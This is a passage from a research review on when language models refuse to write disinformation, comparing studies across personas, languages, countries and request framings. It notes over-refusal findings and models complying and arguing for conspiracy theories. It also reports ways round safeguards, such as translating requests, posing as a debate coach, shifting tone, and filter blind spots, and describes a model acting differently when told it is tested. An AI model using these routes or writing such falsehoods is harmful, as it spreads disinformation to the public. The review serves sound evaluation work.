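Results for some of the personas in *PersonaHate* (2026) suggest another explanation. This study asked three models for hate speech, first directly and then with a persona that seems to have described the speaker, not the reader. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 96% to 30%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 100% to 80% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 100% to 88%. If describing a speaker lowers refusal rates even more than naming an audience does, the audience may not be what matters in the disinformation studies, because any detailed character might make a request look more like fiction or role-play. However, the comparison is loose because hate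 speech is a different task and the study identified refusals by keyword search.

Personas can also affect how often chatbots refuse harmless requests. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured this over-refusal while controlling for the model, the task and the wording. Personas made a difference, especially those involving race, gender or religion, but the model and task mattered more. Naming an audience might therefore raise or lower refusals depending on the group, and an average over 150 personas could hide changes in both directions.

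The group that a text attacks may also matter. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models refused harmful requests about some demographic groups more often than about others. An article written for rural conservatives may attack city liberals, so changing the audience can also change the group it attacks. Researchers would need to keep that group the same to be sure they were measuring the effect of the audience.

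The best control would be a request of the same length with the same style instructions, but for no particular audience. For example, one set of requests could describe rural pensioners and another the general adult public, in the same number of words. If models refused the first set less often, the specific audience would be the cause. A third set, padded with formatting rules instead of a description of readers, would show how much length matters.

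To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in refusal rates such as 22% against 18%, researchers would need about 1,600 independent replies to requests that name an audience and as many to requests that don't. Replies about the same claim are not independent, so they would need many claims, not just many replies to each. They should also send the same requests with true claims, to find out whether naming an audience reduces refusals in general or only refusals to write falsehoods.

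### Newer models

The closest follow-up is *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (Macko, 2026), which used the same six narratives with 16 open-weight models in ten languages, producing 17,280 texts. A third of the requests named no audience, a third named European conservatives and a third named urban residents. Every request also named a social media platform, and half asked for a text arguing against the false narrative.

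Within two model families, the newer versions refused far less often. The table counts a partial refusal or disclaimer as half.

| Model | Refusals | Disclaimers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 21% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% | 9% |

Gemma seems to have refused less often and instead written the text with a warning more often. Most of Llama's refusals disappeared, and it added disclaimers only slightly more often. The three Qwen3 models almost never refused, although the largest added disclaimers to about a fifth of its texts.

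These rates average over requests to support the falsehood and requests to rebut it. Models refused more often when asked to support it, so the rates for disinformation alone must be higher than those in the table. The requests may also have been confusing. Models asked to write against the falsehood supported it about as often as they opposed it, perhaps because the narrative's description was written in its favour.

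Three of the models had also been in the 2024 study. Mistral Nemo refused almost nothing in either study, but Gemma-2-27B went from refusing 66% of requests to 21%, and Llama 3.1 70B went from 5% to 32%. The narratives were the same, but the later study asked for social media posts instead of news articles, used more languages and different judges, and included the rebuttals. Any of these differences could have contributed. Together they changed Gemma's and Llama's refusal rates by much more than naming an audience did in either of the earlier studies.

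Macko doesn't report refusal rates separately for requests with and without an audience, so it's unclear from the study whether the effect persists in newer models. There also appears to be no published comparison for the commercial chatbots of late 2026. The data for a partial answer exist, since a third of the 17,280 texts had no named audience. But the requests with an audience used the long descriptions from the 2024 study, so comparing the two groups wouldn't show whether the audience or the extra text caused any difference.

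## Do the country and the language change the answer?

A model may refuse to write a false article in English but write the same article in Nepali or Urdu. It may also refuse to make an accusation against a British politician but make the same one against a Lebanese politician. Khan and colleagues measured these differences with GlobalLies, a dataset they released in April 2026. The two models they tested most thoroughly, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, both date from 2024.

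Researchers from eight regions (the United States, Turkey, Pakistan, Nigeria, Nepal, Iran, Cameroon and the Arab countries) searched local fact-checking sites for false claims that had spread in 2025 and could do harm. They turned 440 of these into requests for an article and translated each request by hand into English, Arabic, French, Turkish, Farsi, Urdu, Nepali and Igbo, a language of south-eastern Nigeria. They sent all 3,520 versions to both models, and a native speaker read each reply and recorded whether the model had complied or refused.

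Llama wrote the smallest share of articles, 68%, for American claims in English. In Nepali it wrote more than 97% for every region. GPT-4o often reached 100% in Urdu. Because the claims were the same in every language, the gaps between languages must come from the language or the translation. For claims from Cameroon, where English and French are both official languages, GPT-4o wrote 77% of the articles in English and 93% in French. Someone who gets a refusal in English could therefore translate the request into another language, then translate the article back.

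The differences between regions are harder to interpret because each region supplied its own 50 to 60 claims. Llama was most cautious about American claims in every language, but those claims may have been easier to recognise as false. With so few claims, the 68% also has a margin of error of about 12 points. Llama wrote 69% of the articles on Nigerian claims in English, which is almost the same rate.

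### The same claim about 195 countries

To compare countries fairly, Khan and colleagues replaced the country, city, person or group in each claim with a blank. One template was a request for an article about two cases of Marburg virus in a country, and another was for an article about a city that bans women from driving. They filled the blanks with names from 195 countries and collected 669,280 replies from Llama. They also used Llama to judge the replies, which it did with about 90% accuracy.

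In English, Llama wrote about 65% of the requested articles on Australia and 66% of those on the United States and the United Kingdom. The rate was 82% for Yemen and 83% for Eswatini. Two other models, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B, complied least often when the claims were about North America.

Khan and colleagues compared these rates with the Human Development Index (HDI), a United Nations score from 0 to 1 that combines life expectancy, schooling and income. They used the HDI as a rough guide to how much text about a country exists online. In English the correlation was −0.355, so Llama tended to write more falsehoods about countries with a lower HDI. With this many countries, a correlation of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

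But the correlation is modest, and HDI accounts for only about 13% of the variation between countries. The fitted line predicts a rate less than 4 points lower for a country with an HDI of 0.95 than for one at 0.5, while the actual rates span 20 points. One reason is that HDI measures living standards rather than how much has been written about a country, and a small rich country may have much less written about it than a large poor one. Each country's rate also has a margin of error of up to 4 points, which adds scatter.

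The table gives Llama's rates in all eight languages. The last two columns compare templates that name a public figure, such as a celebrity, with templates that name a country.

| Language | Lowest and highest country | Correlation with HDI | Claims naming a public figure | Claims naming a country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63% to 83% | −0.35 | 41% | 77% |
| French | 56% to 75% | −0.42 | 37% | 70% |
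| Arabic | 71% to 84% | −0.20 | 69% | 80% |
| Turkish | 83% to 93% | −0.28 | 83% | 90% |
| Igbo | 65% to 81% | −0.15 | 62% | 76% |
| Nepali | 73% to 87% | −0.10 | 76% | 81% |
| Urdu | 60% to 79% | −0.05 | 68% | 74% |
| Farsi | 0% to 89% | 0.01 | 58% | 62% |

The correlations for Nepali, Urdu and Farsi are not statistically significant. The zero in the Farsi row is probably a data error, since no country falls below 55% in any other language.

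These figures don't match the human coding. Native speakers found that Llama wrote at least 97% of the articles in Nepali, but in these figures no country exceeds 87%. English had the lowest rates in the human coding, but here French is lower. The judge's errors may explain the difference, because a judge that mislabels a tenth of replies would turn a true rate of 97% into about 88%. The judge was also noticeably less accurate in Igbo than in the other languages. Comparisons between countries within one language are more reliable, since the judge's errors should affect all countries about equally.

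### Fewer refusals, but worse text

Macko also found the most refusals in English. On average, the 16 models refused 19% of requests in English, 13% in Ukrainian, 11% in German, 5% in Hungarian, and between 7% and 9% in Czech, Slovak, Polish, Croatian, Slovenian and Estonian. Disclaimers were also most common in English, at 28%, compared with 21% in German and about 15% in the other languages. These averages include requests for posts rebutting the falsehood, which the models refused less often.

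A propagandist would gain less from switching languages than these rates suggest. LLM judges found noise, such as redundant text, in 2% of the English posts but in at least 30% of the posts in every other language except German. About a quarter of the Slovak posts were not properly in Slovak. Someone working in Hungarian would meet fewer refusals than in English but would have to discard more of the output. Some of the models were also very small, and a model that can't write a coherent post in Hungarian may also be unable to write a coherent refusal.

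### Training, knowledge or plausibility?

One explanation is that developers do less safety fine-tuning in some languages. Llama 3.3 officially supports only two of the languages in GlobalLies, English and French. Microsoft's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct NIM microservice*, a catalogue entry for the model, strongly discourages developers from using it for conversation in unsupported languages without adding their own safeguards. Llama's results for claims about public figures fit this explanation. In English and French, its compliance rate was more than 30 percentage points lower when the claim named a public figure instead of a country. In the other six languages, the gap was 14 points or less. Safety training seems to have made Llama more cautious about harming people's reputations mainly in the languages that Meta, its developer, supports.

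Differences in safety training don't explain GPT-4o's results in Igbo so well. GPT-4o complied less often in Igbo than in other languages, even though Igbo has much less text online than the other seven and so should have had the least safety training. Khan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o tends to refuse when its knowledge is poor. If so, the low rate is weak evidence about safety training, and GPT-4o might decline honest requests in Igbo as well. Khan and colleagues did not report how GPT-4o handled true claims, which would have tested this.

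Igbo is not the only exception. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) measured refusals of harmful requests in general, not just disinformation. Gemma 3 27B refused 72% in English and 93% in Kannada, a language of southern India, while Qwen3 32B refused 81% in English and 64% in Kannada. So a language with fewer speakers online can make one model stricter and another more lenient. When the prompt said that the exchange was a test, Qwen's rates rose to 92% in English and 89% in Kannada, which nearly closed the gap. Qwen could evidently recognise and refuse most of the harmful requests in Kannada, but did so less reliably when it wasn't told it was being tested.

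Khan and colleagues also looked for a correlation between Llama's compliance in a language and that language's share of mC4, a large collection of web text, but found no significant one. With only eight languages, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.7 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

Safety training in a language can't easily explain why Llama treated countries differently when the prompts were all in English, unless the training examples were mostly about American and British subjects. A second possible explanation is that models have less information about some countries. A model that doesn't recognise the name of a politician in Eswatini may not detect that the request would defame a real person. Unrecognised names can't explain the whole gap, though, because at most about a fifth of the templates have a blank for a person's name.

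*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that knowledge plays a role. The researchers asked five models to describe 500 contested historical events, such as massacres that a government had denied. When the request was neutral, more than 35% of the replies about Guinea, chosen for its limited documentation, strayed from the factual account. The rate was about 11% for Germany and 12% for Russia. Documentation doesn't fully explain the differences, since the rate for the United Kingdom was almost 23%.

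Having accurate information about an event did little to keep the models from giving a false version when the user asked for one. Between 81% and 97% of replies to these requests were non-factual, depending on the model. The rate was above 94% in three of the five models, so those three can have given few factual replies, even about the well-documented German and Russian events.

The third explanation is that some false claims are more believable about some countries than others. Two cases of Marburg virus would be less surprising in central Africa, where the disease has broken out before, than in Australia. Khan and colleagues checked 50 of the filled-in templates and agreed that only two could be true, but a false claim can still be plausible. A model that refuses only what sounds absurd would write more falsehoods about countries with frequent epidemics or political violence, many of which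 have a low HDI. This could produce the country gap even if the model had equal knowledge of every country.

How plausible a false claim looks may also depend on the language. NewsGuard's *AI’s Multilingual Failure* (2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages and found failure rates of 55% in Russian and 51% in Chinese, compared with 43% in English and 34% in French. NewsGuard attributes the difference to state-controlled media, which can make a false claim look well supported in those languages. These rates mostly reflect answers to questions. When asked to write false articles, most of the models that Leite and colleagues tested refused more often in Russian than in English.

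Local politics also seems to affect which falsehoods models refuse to write. *Anecdoctoring* (Cuevas, Dash and colleagues, 2025) found that four models from 2024 most often refused public-health narratives in both the United States and India. In India, the other refusals mainly concerned religious and ethno-nationalist narratives.

The evidence fits a mixture of the three explanations better than any one of them. To help tell them apart, researchers could ask each model whether a claim is true, in the same language as the request for an article. The gap is in the model's safety training if it rates the claim false but writes the article anyway, and in its knowledge if it rates the claim true.

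### What a platform filter can miss

A platform filter may not make up for a model's weakness in a language, because the filter can be weak in that language too. Llama Guard 3 flagged 42.6% of the English requests but only 9.1% of the same requests in Igbo. The other languages ranged from 32% in Farsi to 50% in Urdu. Official language support doesn't explain the order. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* lists English and French among the filter's supported languages but none of the other six, yet the filter flagged more requests in Urdu and Arabic than in either. Khan and colleagues report these rates only for false claims, so the filter may flag more of everything in Urdu.

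In Igbo, both the filter and the model were weak. Based on the averages for each type of claim, Llama wrote about three-quarters of the articles in both English and Igbo. If the filter and the model erred independently, about 43% of the English requests and 67% of the Igbo ones would get past both. The true English figure is probably higher, because the filter and the model both react to attacks on named people and would tend to stop the same requests.

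False claims about public health, like false employment figures, can fall outside the categories of Meta's *Llama Guard 3* filter. Its defamation category covers only verifiably false content likely to damage the reputation of a real, living person. Its elections category covers false information about electoral systems and processes, such as when and where to vote. An article about an invented disease outbreak fits neither. A news story about an outbreak or the job market doesn't necessarily give advice, so it may also fall outside the category for specialised medical and financial advice.

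Businesses can add their own categories, but a rule against misinformation may not help much. Khan and colleagues gave ShieldGemma 27B, a filter from Google, a policy that banned demonstrably false claims and unsupported conspiracy theories. It flagged 6% of the English requests and none of the Igbo ones. A filter can often recognise a request for bomb-making instructions from its wording, but checking a claim about job losses takes facts that the request doesn't contain. Meta acknowledges that judging defamation and election claims may require up-to-date factual knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where these harms matter most.

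### Searching before writing

Khan and colleagues also tried retrieval, in which a system looks up a claim before writing about it. Llama turned each request into a search query, and a search service returned five web documents. After discarding unreliable sources, the system classified each claim as factual or non-factual and passed on only the factual ones for writing. This reduced the rate at which Llama wrote false articles by up to 53%.

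Retrieval also blocked many articles about true claims. The researchers had collected 400 true claims from the same fact-checking sources. Llama wrote nearly all the articles about them without retrieval, but considerably fewer with it. The classifier's instructions covered documents that supported or contradicted a claim, but not documents that did neither. Khan and colleagues think the classifier probably rejected claims when it couldn't find clear confirmation.

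Retrieval was most accurate for claims about the United States, and it often worked best when the language of the request matched the country, as with Nepali requests about Nepal. It did worse on mismatches such as a Turkish request about Cameroon, and accuracy in Igbo was low throughout. A system might do better by searching in the country's language instead of the user's, though this would help little where few news sources are online.

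Khan and colleagues suggest that developers could let models write news articles only when reliable sources confirm the information, with an exemption for verified journalists. Judging by their results, this rule would stop many false stories but also block true ones, especially in languages such as Igbo. Local reporters would depend most on the exemption because they are often the first to publish a story.

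## How much does the framing of the request matter?

A user can present the same claim as a campaign message, a classroom exercise or a plain request. In the health tests described earlier, adding a role or a fictional purpose turned Gemini's refusals into near-total compliance. *DeflectBench* tests framing in more detail, combining each of its 80 claims with 15 requests that vary the user's stated purpose and the description of the task. In 2026, Kanke sent each combination five times to each of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, and received 23,990 valid replies.

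These requests bear only indirectly on misinformation, because the user wants a fallacy that avoids answering the claim, not an article that supports it. A whataboutism points to someone else's wrongdoing, an ad hominem attacks the person who made the claim, and a red herring changes the subject. If the claim is that Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, a whataboutism might bring up controversies at an earlier tournament.

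Only 20 of the 80 claims are false, and most of those are basic factual errors, such as that Lake Baikal is in Brazil. The other 60 are split evenly among true statements, widely shared opinions and contested opinions. None is about vaccines or a rigged election. Distracting people from a false claim may do some good. The request is most clearly deceptive when the claim is true, such as that human activity has caused global warming, because the user wants to steer people away from a fact.

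### Seven ways to ask

The 15 requests fall into seven framings. The table shows how often each model refused.

| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a named fallacy | 37.6% | 32.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Named fallacy, for a political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Named fallacy, for a debate coach's students | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
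| Named fallacy, with a stated wish to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Model chooses one of the three fallacies | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Plain request to deflect, no fallacy named | 67.5% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Request to deflect for a political campaign, no fallacy named | 72.0% | 90.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 refused all of the roughly 1,200 campaign requests that named a fallacy, but none of the coaching requests about the same claims. It refused to help a campaign change the subject even when the topic was the depth of Lake Baikal. Claude also refused campaign requests far more often than coaching requests. DeepSeek and Grok almost never refused, whatever the user said.

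GPT-5.5's refusals depended heavily on how candid the user was. It refused almost everyone who mentioned a campaign or admitted wanting to manipulate an opponent, but a person with bad intentions has little reason to mention either. When the user gave no purpose and named no fallacy, GPT-5.5 refused only 2% of the time.

Rewording a request also worked much better than repeating it. For about 92% of the combinations of claim and request, GPT-5.5 either refused all five times or never refused, so the randomness in its word choice had little effect on whether it refused.

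The averages for the first four framings hide large differences between the fallacies. The next table shows each fallacy separately for the two models that refused often.

| Framing | Claude, ad hominem | Claude, whataboutism | Claude, red herring | GPT-5.5, ad hominem | GPT-5.5, whataboutism | GPT-5.5, red herring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 96.5% | 14.8% | 1.5% | 89.5% | 3.5% | 5.5% |
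| Political campaign | 100% | 78.2% | 77.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Debate coach | 0% | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wish to manipulate | 100% | 9.0% | 89.5% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

With a plain request, both models refused to write most personal attacks and wrote nearly all the red herrings. Kanke points out that the requests for personal attacks named a fictional opponent, while the requests for the other two fallacies did not, so the models may have been reacting to the name. But naming the opponent didn't always make Claude refuse. When a request named the opponent and let the model choose the fallacy, Claude refused less than 1% of the time. It chose the personal attack more often than the other fallacies, though it usually added heavy caveats.

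Claude also reacted inconsistently to an admission of bad intent. When the user said they wanted to manipulate the opponent, Claude's refusal rate rose from under 2% to almost 90% for red herrings but fell from 15% to 9% for whataboutism.

Each framing uses only one basic wording, and the framings differ in several ways at once, including the user's role, the stated purpose and the kind of output requested. Together these features have a very large effect, but the results don't show how much each one contributes, or whether another sentence about a political campaign would have had the same effect.

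### How much the claim matters

The refusal rate for individual claims ranged from 19.3% to 30.3%, a spread of only 11 percentage points. Kanke contrasts this with GPT-5.5's refusal rate, which changed by nearly 100 points depending on the framing. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the figures for claims average all four models, including two that almost never refused. For Claude and GPT-5.5 alone, the rates must have ranged from about 38% to 60%, a spread of about 22 points. The same two models refused, on average, 0.3% of coaching requests and 93% of requests for campaigns that named a fallacy, so changing the framing still affected their refusal rate about four times as much as changing the claim.

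Whether the claim was true made little difference on average. The four models together refused 27.1% of requests about true claims, 24.7% about widely shared opinions, 23.2% about contested opinions and 25.5% about false claims. But Claude refused 54.3% of requests about true claims and 38.7% about contested opinions, while GPT-5.5's rates, calculated from these figures, were about 54% for both. So Claude accounts for almost all of the small difference in the average.

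The task is to avoid the claim, so a model sensitive to truth should refuse most often when the claim is true. Kanke describes Claude's pattern as the opposite of what a purely content-based filter would produce, but that description would be right if the task were to argue for the claim. In eight replies, Claude gave the claim's truth as its reason for refusing, for example by saying that Argentina really did win the World Cup. Eight of about 6,000 replies are weak evidence of a general policy, but the difference of almost 16 points suggests that the claim had at least some effect on Claude's refusals.

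### Two models that refuse equally often

Claude and GPT-5.5 refused similar shares of all requests (47.3% and 52.8%), but their other replies were very different, as the next table shows. A study that counted only refusals would have missed this difference. The table's categories overlap because a reply can carry both a label and heavy caveats.

| Model | Refusal | Soft refusal | Labelled compliance | Clean compliance | Any fallacy produced |
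|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.3% | 24.6% | 51.2% | 0.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 1.7% | 33.0% | 14.4% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3% | 3.6% | 19.3% | 79.9% | 99.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 31.4% | 68.9% | 99.9% |

Claude produced a fallacy without identifying it or adding a warning in only about 15 replies (0.3%), compared with more than 850 for GPT-5.5. About a quarter of Claude's replies included caveats strong enough to count as a soft refusal. That figure is less certain than the others because the two judges often disagreed about which replies were soft refusals.

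GPT-5.5's 14.4% clean compliance rate depends heavily on the mix of requests. The plain requests for a whataboutism, a red herring and an unspecified deflection were only three of the 15, but they produced about 94% of its clean compliance. GPT-5.5 complied cleanly with the request for an unspecified deflection 91% of the time. A request that names a fallacy gives the model a word it can use to label its answer, and without that word GPT-5.5 usually wrote only the deflection. Claude, by contrast, refused more often when the request named no fallacy (70%) than when it named one (44%).

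When Claude and GPT-5.5 complied, they probably wrote the fallacy the user requested nearly every time, although Kanke reports that they substituted a different one about half the time. Kanke's calculation seems to have counted refusals as mismatches. The reported match rates, 52.7% for Claude and 42.2% for GPT-5.5, are almost exactly the shares of all replies to such requests, including refusals, that contained any fallacy.

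### Can the user delete the label?

When the user claimed to be a debate coach, between 89% and 99% of each model's replies were labelled as compliance. This is unsurprising because the user had asked for an example of a named fallacy to show students. A real coach would want the fallacy named, and developers would probably want their models to help, but someone pretending to be a coach receives the same text.

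Many of the labels would be easy to remove. Kanke instructed the judges to count a label when the model named the fallacy immediately before or after producing it, as in "A whataboutism would be" before the example. On average, GPT-5.5's labelled replies were no longer than its clean ones, which suggests the labels added only a few words. Claude's labelled replies were more than twice as long as its few clean ones, so a user might have to search through more explanation to find the usable part.

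Claude's advantage over GPT-5.5 disappears if users delete the labels, because Claude produced a fallacy in 51.6% of its replies and GPT-5.5 in 47.6%. Some of Claude's fallacies may be harder to reuse because of the caveats, and an example written to teach students might be too obvious to fool anyone. Kanke left open whether labelled text does less harm and did not test the text without its labels.

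Kanke suggests that the company running the chatbot could still use labels to monitor requests for manipulation, since a program can easily search replies for the names of fallacies. The program would also flag every real debate coach, so it would have to check for other signs, such as an unusually large number of requests.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports experiments in which people discussed policy, money or health with a model that was secretly arguing for one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave it the goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics in the first version and 8.8% in the second.

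Both versions changed people's views on policy more than a set of one-sided information cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. The explicit instruction had more effect on some measures in the money and health experiments. On political subjects, at least, a campaigner who is refused a manipulative text might lose little by asking for an ordinary one-sided argument instead.

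### Arguing for conspiracy theories in conversation

Each request in *DeflectBench* is for a single piece of text. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) tested whether models would try to persuade someone over several turns. Its test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, has 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, weakening human control over AI, and acts that almost everyone considers seriously harmful, such as violence and human trafficking.

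The tested model receives a hidden instruction to persuade the user of a statement. Another language model, GPT-4o, plays a user who strongly doubts it. The conversation lasts three rounds, and GPT-4o also judges whether each of the tested model's messages attempts to persuade. The test measures willingness to persuade, not success, so even a weak argument counts as an attempt.

Every model argued for the harmless statements. Most, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, also argued for the conspiracy theories nearly every time. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused to argue for some of them. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that airlines secretly spray chemicals for mind control or population management, and answered the simulated user's doubts one by one.

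Human coders agreed with the GPT-4o judge on 84% of a sample of messages, with a kappa of 0.66. The sample included no conspiracy theories, but the other categories give little reason to think the judge greatly overcounted attempts. Four other models used as judges gave similar results.

On the most harmful topics, GPT-4o refused all 100 requests to help the user carry out the act, but tried to persuade the simulated user to do it in 59 of 100 cases. In other runs, the rate of attempted persuasion ranged from 56% to 74%, depending on which models played the user and the judge.

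Kowal and colleagues conclude that safeguards against harmful acts don't extend to persuading others to commit them. This is probably right, but their comparison changed both the task and who requested it. The user asked for direct help, while the chatbot's operator gave the instruction to persuade. As the health tests suggested, a model may accept from an operator what it would refuse from a user. Having the user ask for the persuasive message would have shown how much of the gap came from the task.

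The researchers also varied the role they gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, describing the models as an online debater, a peer supporter, a virtual influencer, a guide to controversial topics or a political strategist. The role made little difference to how often they refused, even on the most harmful topics, where GPT-4o refused often enough that its refusal rate could have risen or fallen.

This seems to conflict with *DeflectBench*, where mentioning a political campaign changed GPT-5.5's answers completely. This may be partly because all five roles involved influencing people, and none had a protective purpose, such as teaching students to recognise manipulation. The models were also older. The results suggest that giving a model a new role doesn't automatically change its behaviour, and that the role's purpose may matter more.

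### Newer models and conspiracy theories

The same group tested newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 10 February 2026). GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts to persuade on the most harmful topics. They refused to argue for conspiracy theories and for weakening human control of AI 15% to 20% of the time, while their predecessors almost never refused. Both still complied with most requests to promote a conspiracy theory.

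Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for about 90% of the most harmful statements when set to reason briefly before answering, and about 25% when set to reason at length. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rate of 35%. Gemini 3 Pro still complied 75% of the time when the researchers used a plainer instruction, which left out both the mention of a research study and a plea to argue as if the model's life depended on it. The amount of reasoning seems to have affected its answers much more than this change in wording. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the rate was close to zero at every level of reasoning.

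*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used real people instead of simulated ones. The 3,996 American participants each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. The researchers told the model that it could lie. GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where they asked it to, the same rate as a version whose safeguards they had removed, so the safeguards had no visible effect on this task. GPT-5.2 almost always refused.

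GPT-5.2 may have refused because the instruction permitted lying, which made the deception explicit, rather than because OpenAI had solved the problem since GPT-5.1. In *DeflectBench*, GPT-5.5 later refused far more often when the user admitted to bad intentions. A fair comparison would give GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 the same instruction, with and without permission to lie.

The wording of the instruction can also make a model less harmful without causing it to refuse. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, whichever side it took. When it promoted a conspiracy theory, the share of its checkable claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Participants' belief in the theory rose by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 11.9 points without the instruction. A propagandist would not add such an instruction, but a company could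 build it into its chatbot. Some harm would remain, because a model can still mislead people by selecting true facts.

### Polite, hurried and emotional requests

A user can also change the tone of a request without giving a new purpose. *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models* (Vinay, Spitale and colleagues, 2025) tested four OpenAI models by requesting social media posts on 11 subjects, including vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth. The team worded each request politely, neutrally and impolitely, and collected 19,800 posts. Two of its members checked every post by hand. The table shows how many posts contained false or misleading content, including those with a disclaimer.

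| Model and role | Polite | Neutral | Impolite |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 78% | 67% | 59% |
| davinci-003 | 90% | 86% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023 version), "AI assistant" | 94% | 77% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, "helpful assistant" | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version), "AI assistant" | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4, "helpful assistant" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo in its neutral role, the polite request succeeded more than three times as often as the impolite one. The effect almost disappeared when the hidden instruction described the model as helpful. GPT-4 wrote nearly all the posts regardless of tone, so there were few refusals for politeness to change.

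It is also doubtful that politeness caused the difference. The researchers used one wording for each tone, and the impolite one was mainly impatient, with the user complaining of having no time to waste. They had asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to write one polite request that it would probably fulfil and one impolite request that it probably wouldn't. This favours wordings that produce a difference, whether or not politeness is the reason. Every request also asked for a post by an invented character who enjoys spreading disinformation, so even the neutral version involved role-play.

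The effect of the word "helpful" is also uncertain. The published paper gives the instruction as a simple description of a helpful assistant. The earlier version, *Emotional Manipulation Through Prompt Engineering Amplifies Disinformation Generation* (Vinay, Spitale and colleagues, 2024), describes it as an instruction to help researchers who are fighting disinformation, which would be a much stronger framing because it gives the model a good reason to comply.

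The newer models sometimes added a note identifying the post as disinformation, an early example of labelled compliance. The 2024 version found no clear pattern in when they did so. The researchers counted only notes that came before or after the post. Some posts also contained a fake disclaimer, such as advice to consult a healthcare professional, which made the falsehood look more responsible. An LLM judge or a keyword search could mistake such a disclaimer for a real warning.

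OpenAI has since replaced all four models. Later evidence gives little reason to think that emotional wording reliably gets chatbots to comply with harmful requests. *EmoRSS* (2026) compared plain and emotional versions of the same requests in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Emotional wording made both models more likely to refuse harmless requests but had no consistent effect on harmful ones. The main harm may therefore be to honest users who are upset. Emotion is different from politeness, so this doesn't directly contradict the earlier result.

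### Telling the model that the claim is true

Models refused least often when the instruction presented the falsehood as something the model believed. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) simulated small social networks made up entirely of language models. One member had to spread a false claim by sending messages and publishing a post of 200 to 300 words. They used 540 claims and counted how often each model refused to write the first post.

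Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 times (2.4%) and Claude Opus 5 refused three times (0.6%). The other eight models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, four Qwen3 models and two Llama models) never refused.

These rates are weak evidence of how often the models would refuse to write that a vaccine is deadly. The instruction told the model that it believed the claim and should argue for it confidently, without mentioning that the claim was false. Most of the claims were also about invented things unrelated to politics or health, such as a new member of a pop group, a fitness tracker or a mathematical object. A model has no reliable way to verify that a company didn't release a particular wristband, and a post about one would do little harm in most settings.

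The models had some grounds for doubt. When the researchers asked them about the claims directly, without any supporting material, GPT-5.5 accepted 2.6% and the two Claude models less than 1%. The others accepted between 0% and 9%. These models could also answer that they were uncertain, so not accepting a claim doesn't mean they knew it was false. But they still wrote confident posts about claims they would not have endorsed if asked.

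The required format may have lowered the refusal rate further. The model had to return only a title and a body, which left no obvious place for a warning. Yu and colleagues counted only explicit refusals, so they would have missed any weakening of the false claim within the post. In one post about an invented Xiaomi wristband, GPT-5.5 wrote that listings for other Xiaomi bands were not evidence of the wristband's launch, but then used them to make the product sound plausible.

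A quarter of the claims were impossible by definition or under the laws of physics, such as that there is a largest prime number. A model wouldn't need to search the news to know these were false. The researchers don't report which claims the Claude models refused, but even if all 13 of Sonnet 5's refusals were for impossible claims, it would have refused fewer than 10% of the impossible claims. GPT-5.5 wrote a post for every impossible claim.

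## Why do models respond to wording more than to falsity?

In Kanke's tests, rewording a request could take GPT-5.5 from refusing nothing to refusing everything, while it hardly mattered whether the claim was true. One possible reason is that models learned to refuse requests that resemble their training examples. The internal process that produces a refusal may also be too simple to consider many factors. Responding to a stated purpose may be sensible, because the same text can be harmless or harmful depending on how it is used. Or the model may fail to identify the claim as false.

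These explanations can all be partly right, but their remedies differ. Web search would help a model that lacks the facts, but not one that has them but doesn't use them.

### Cues learned from training examples

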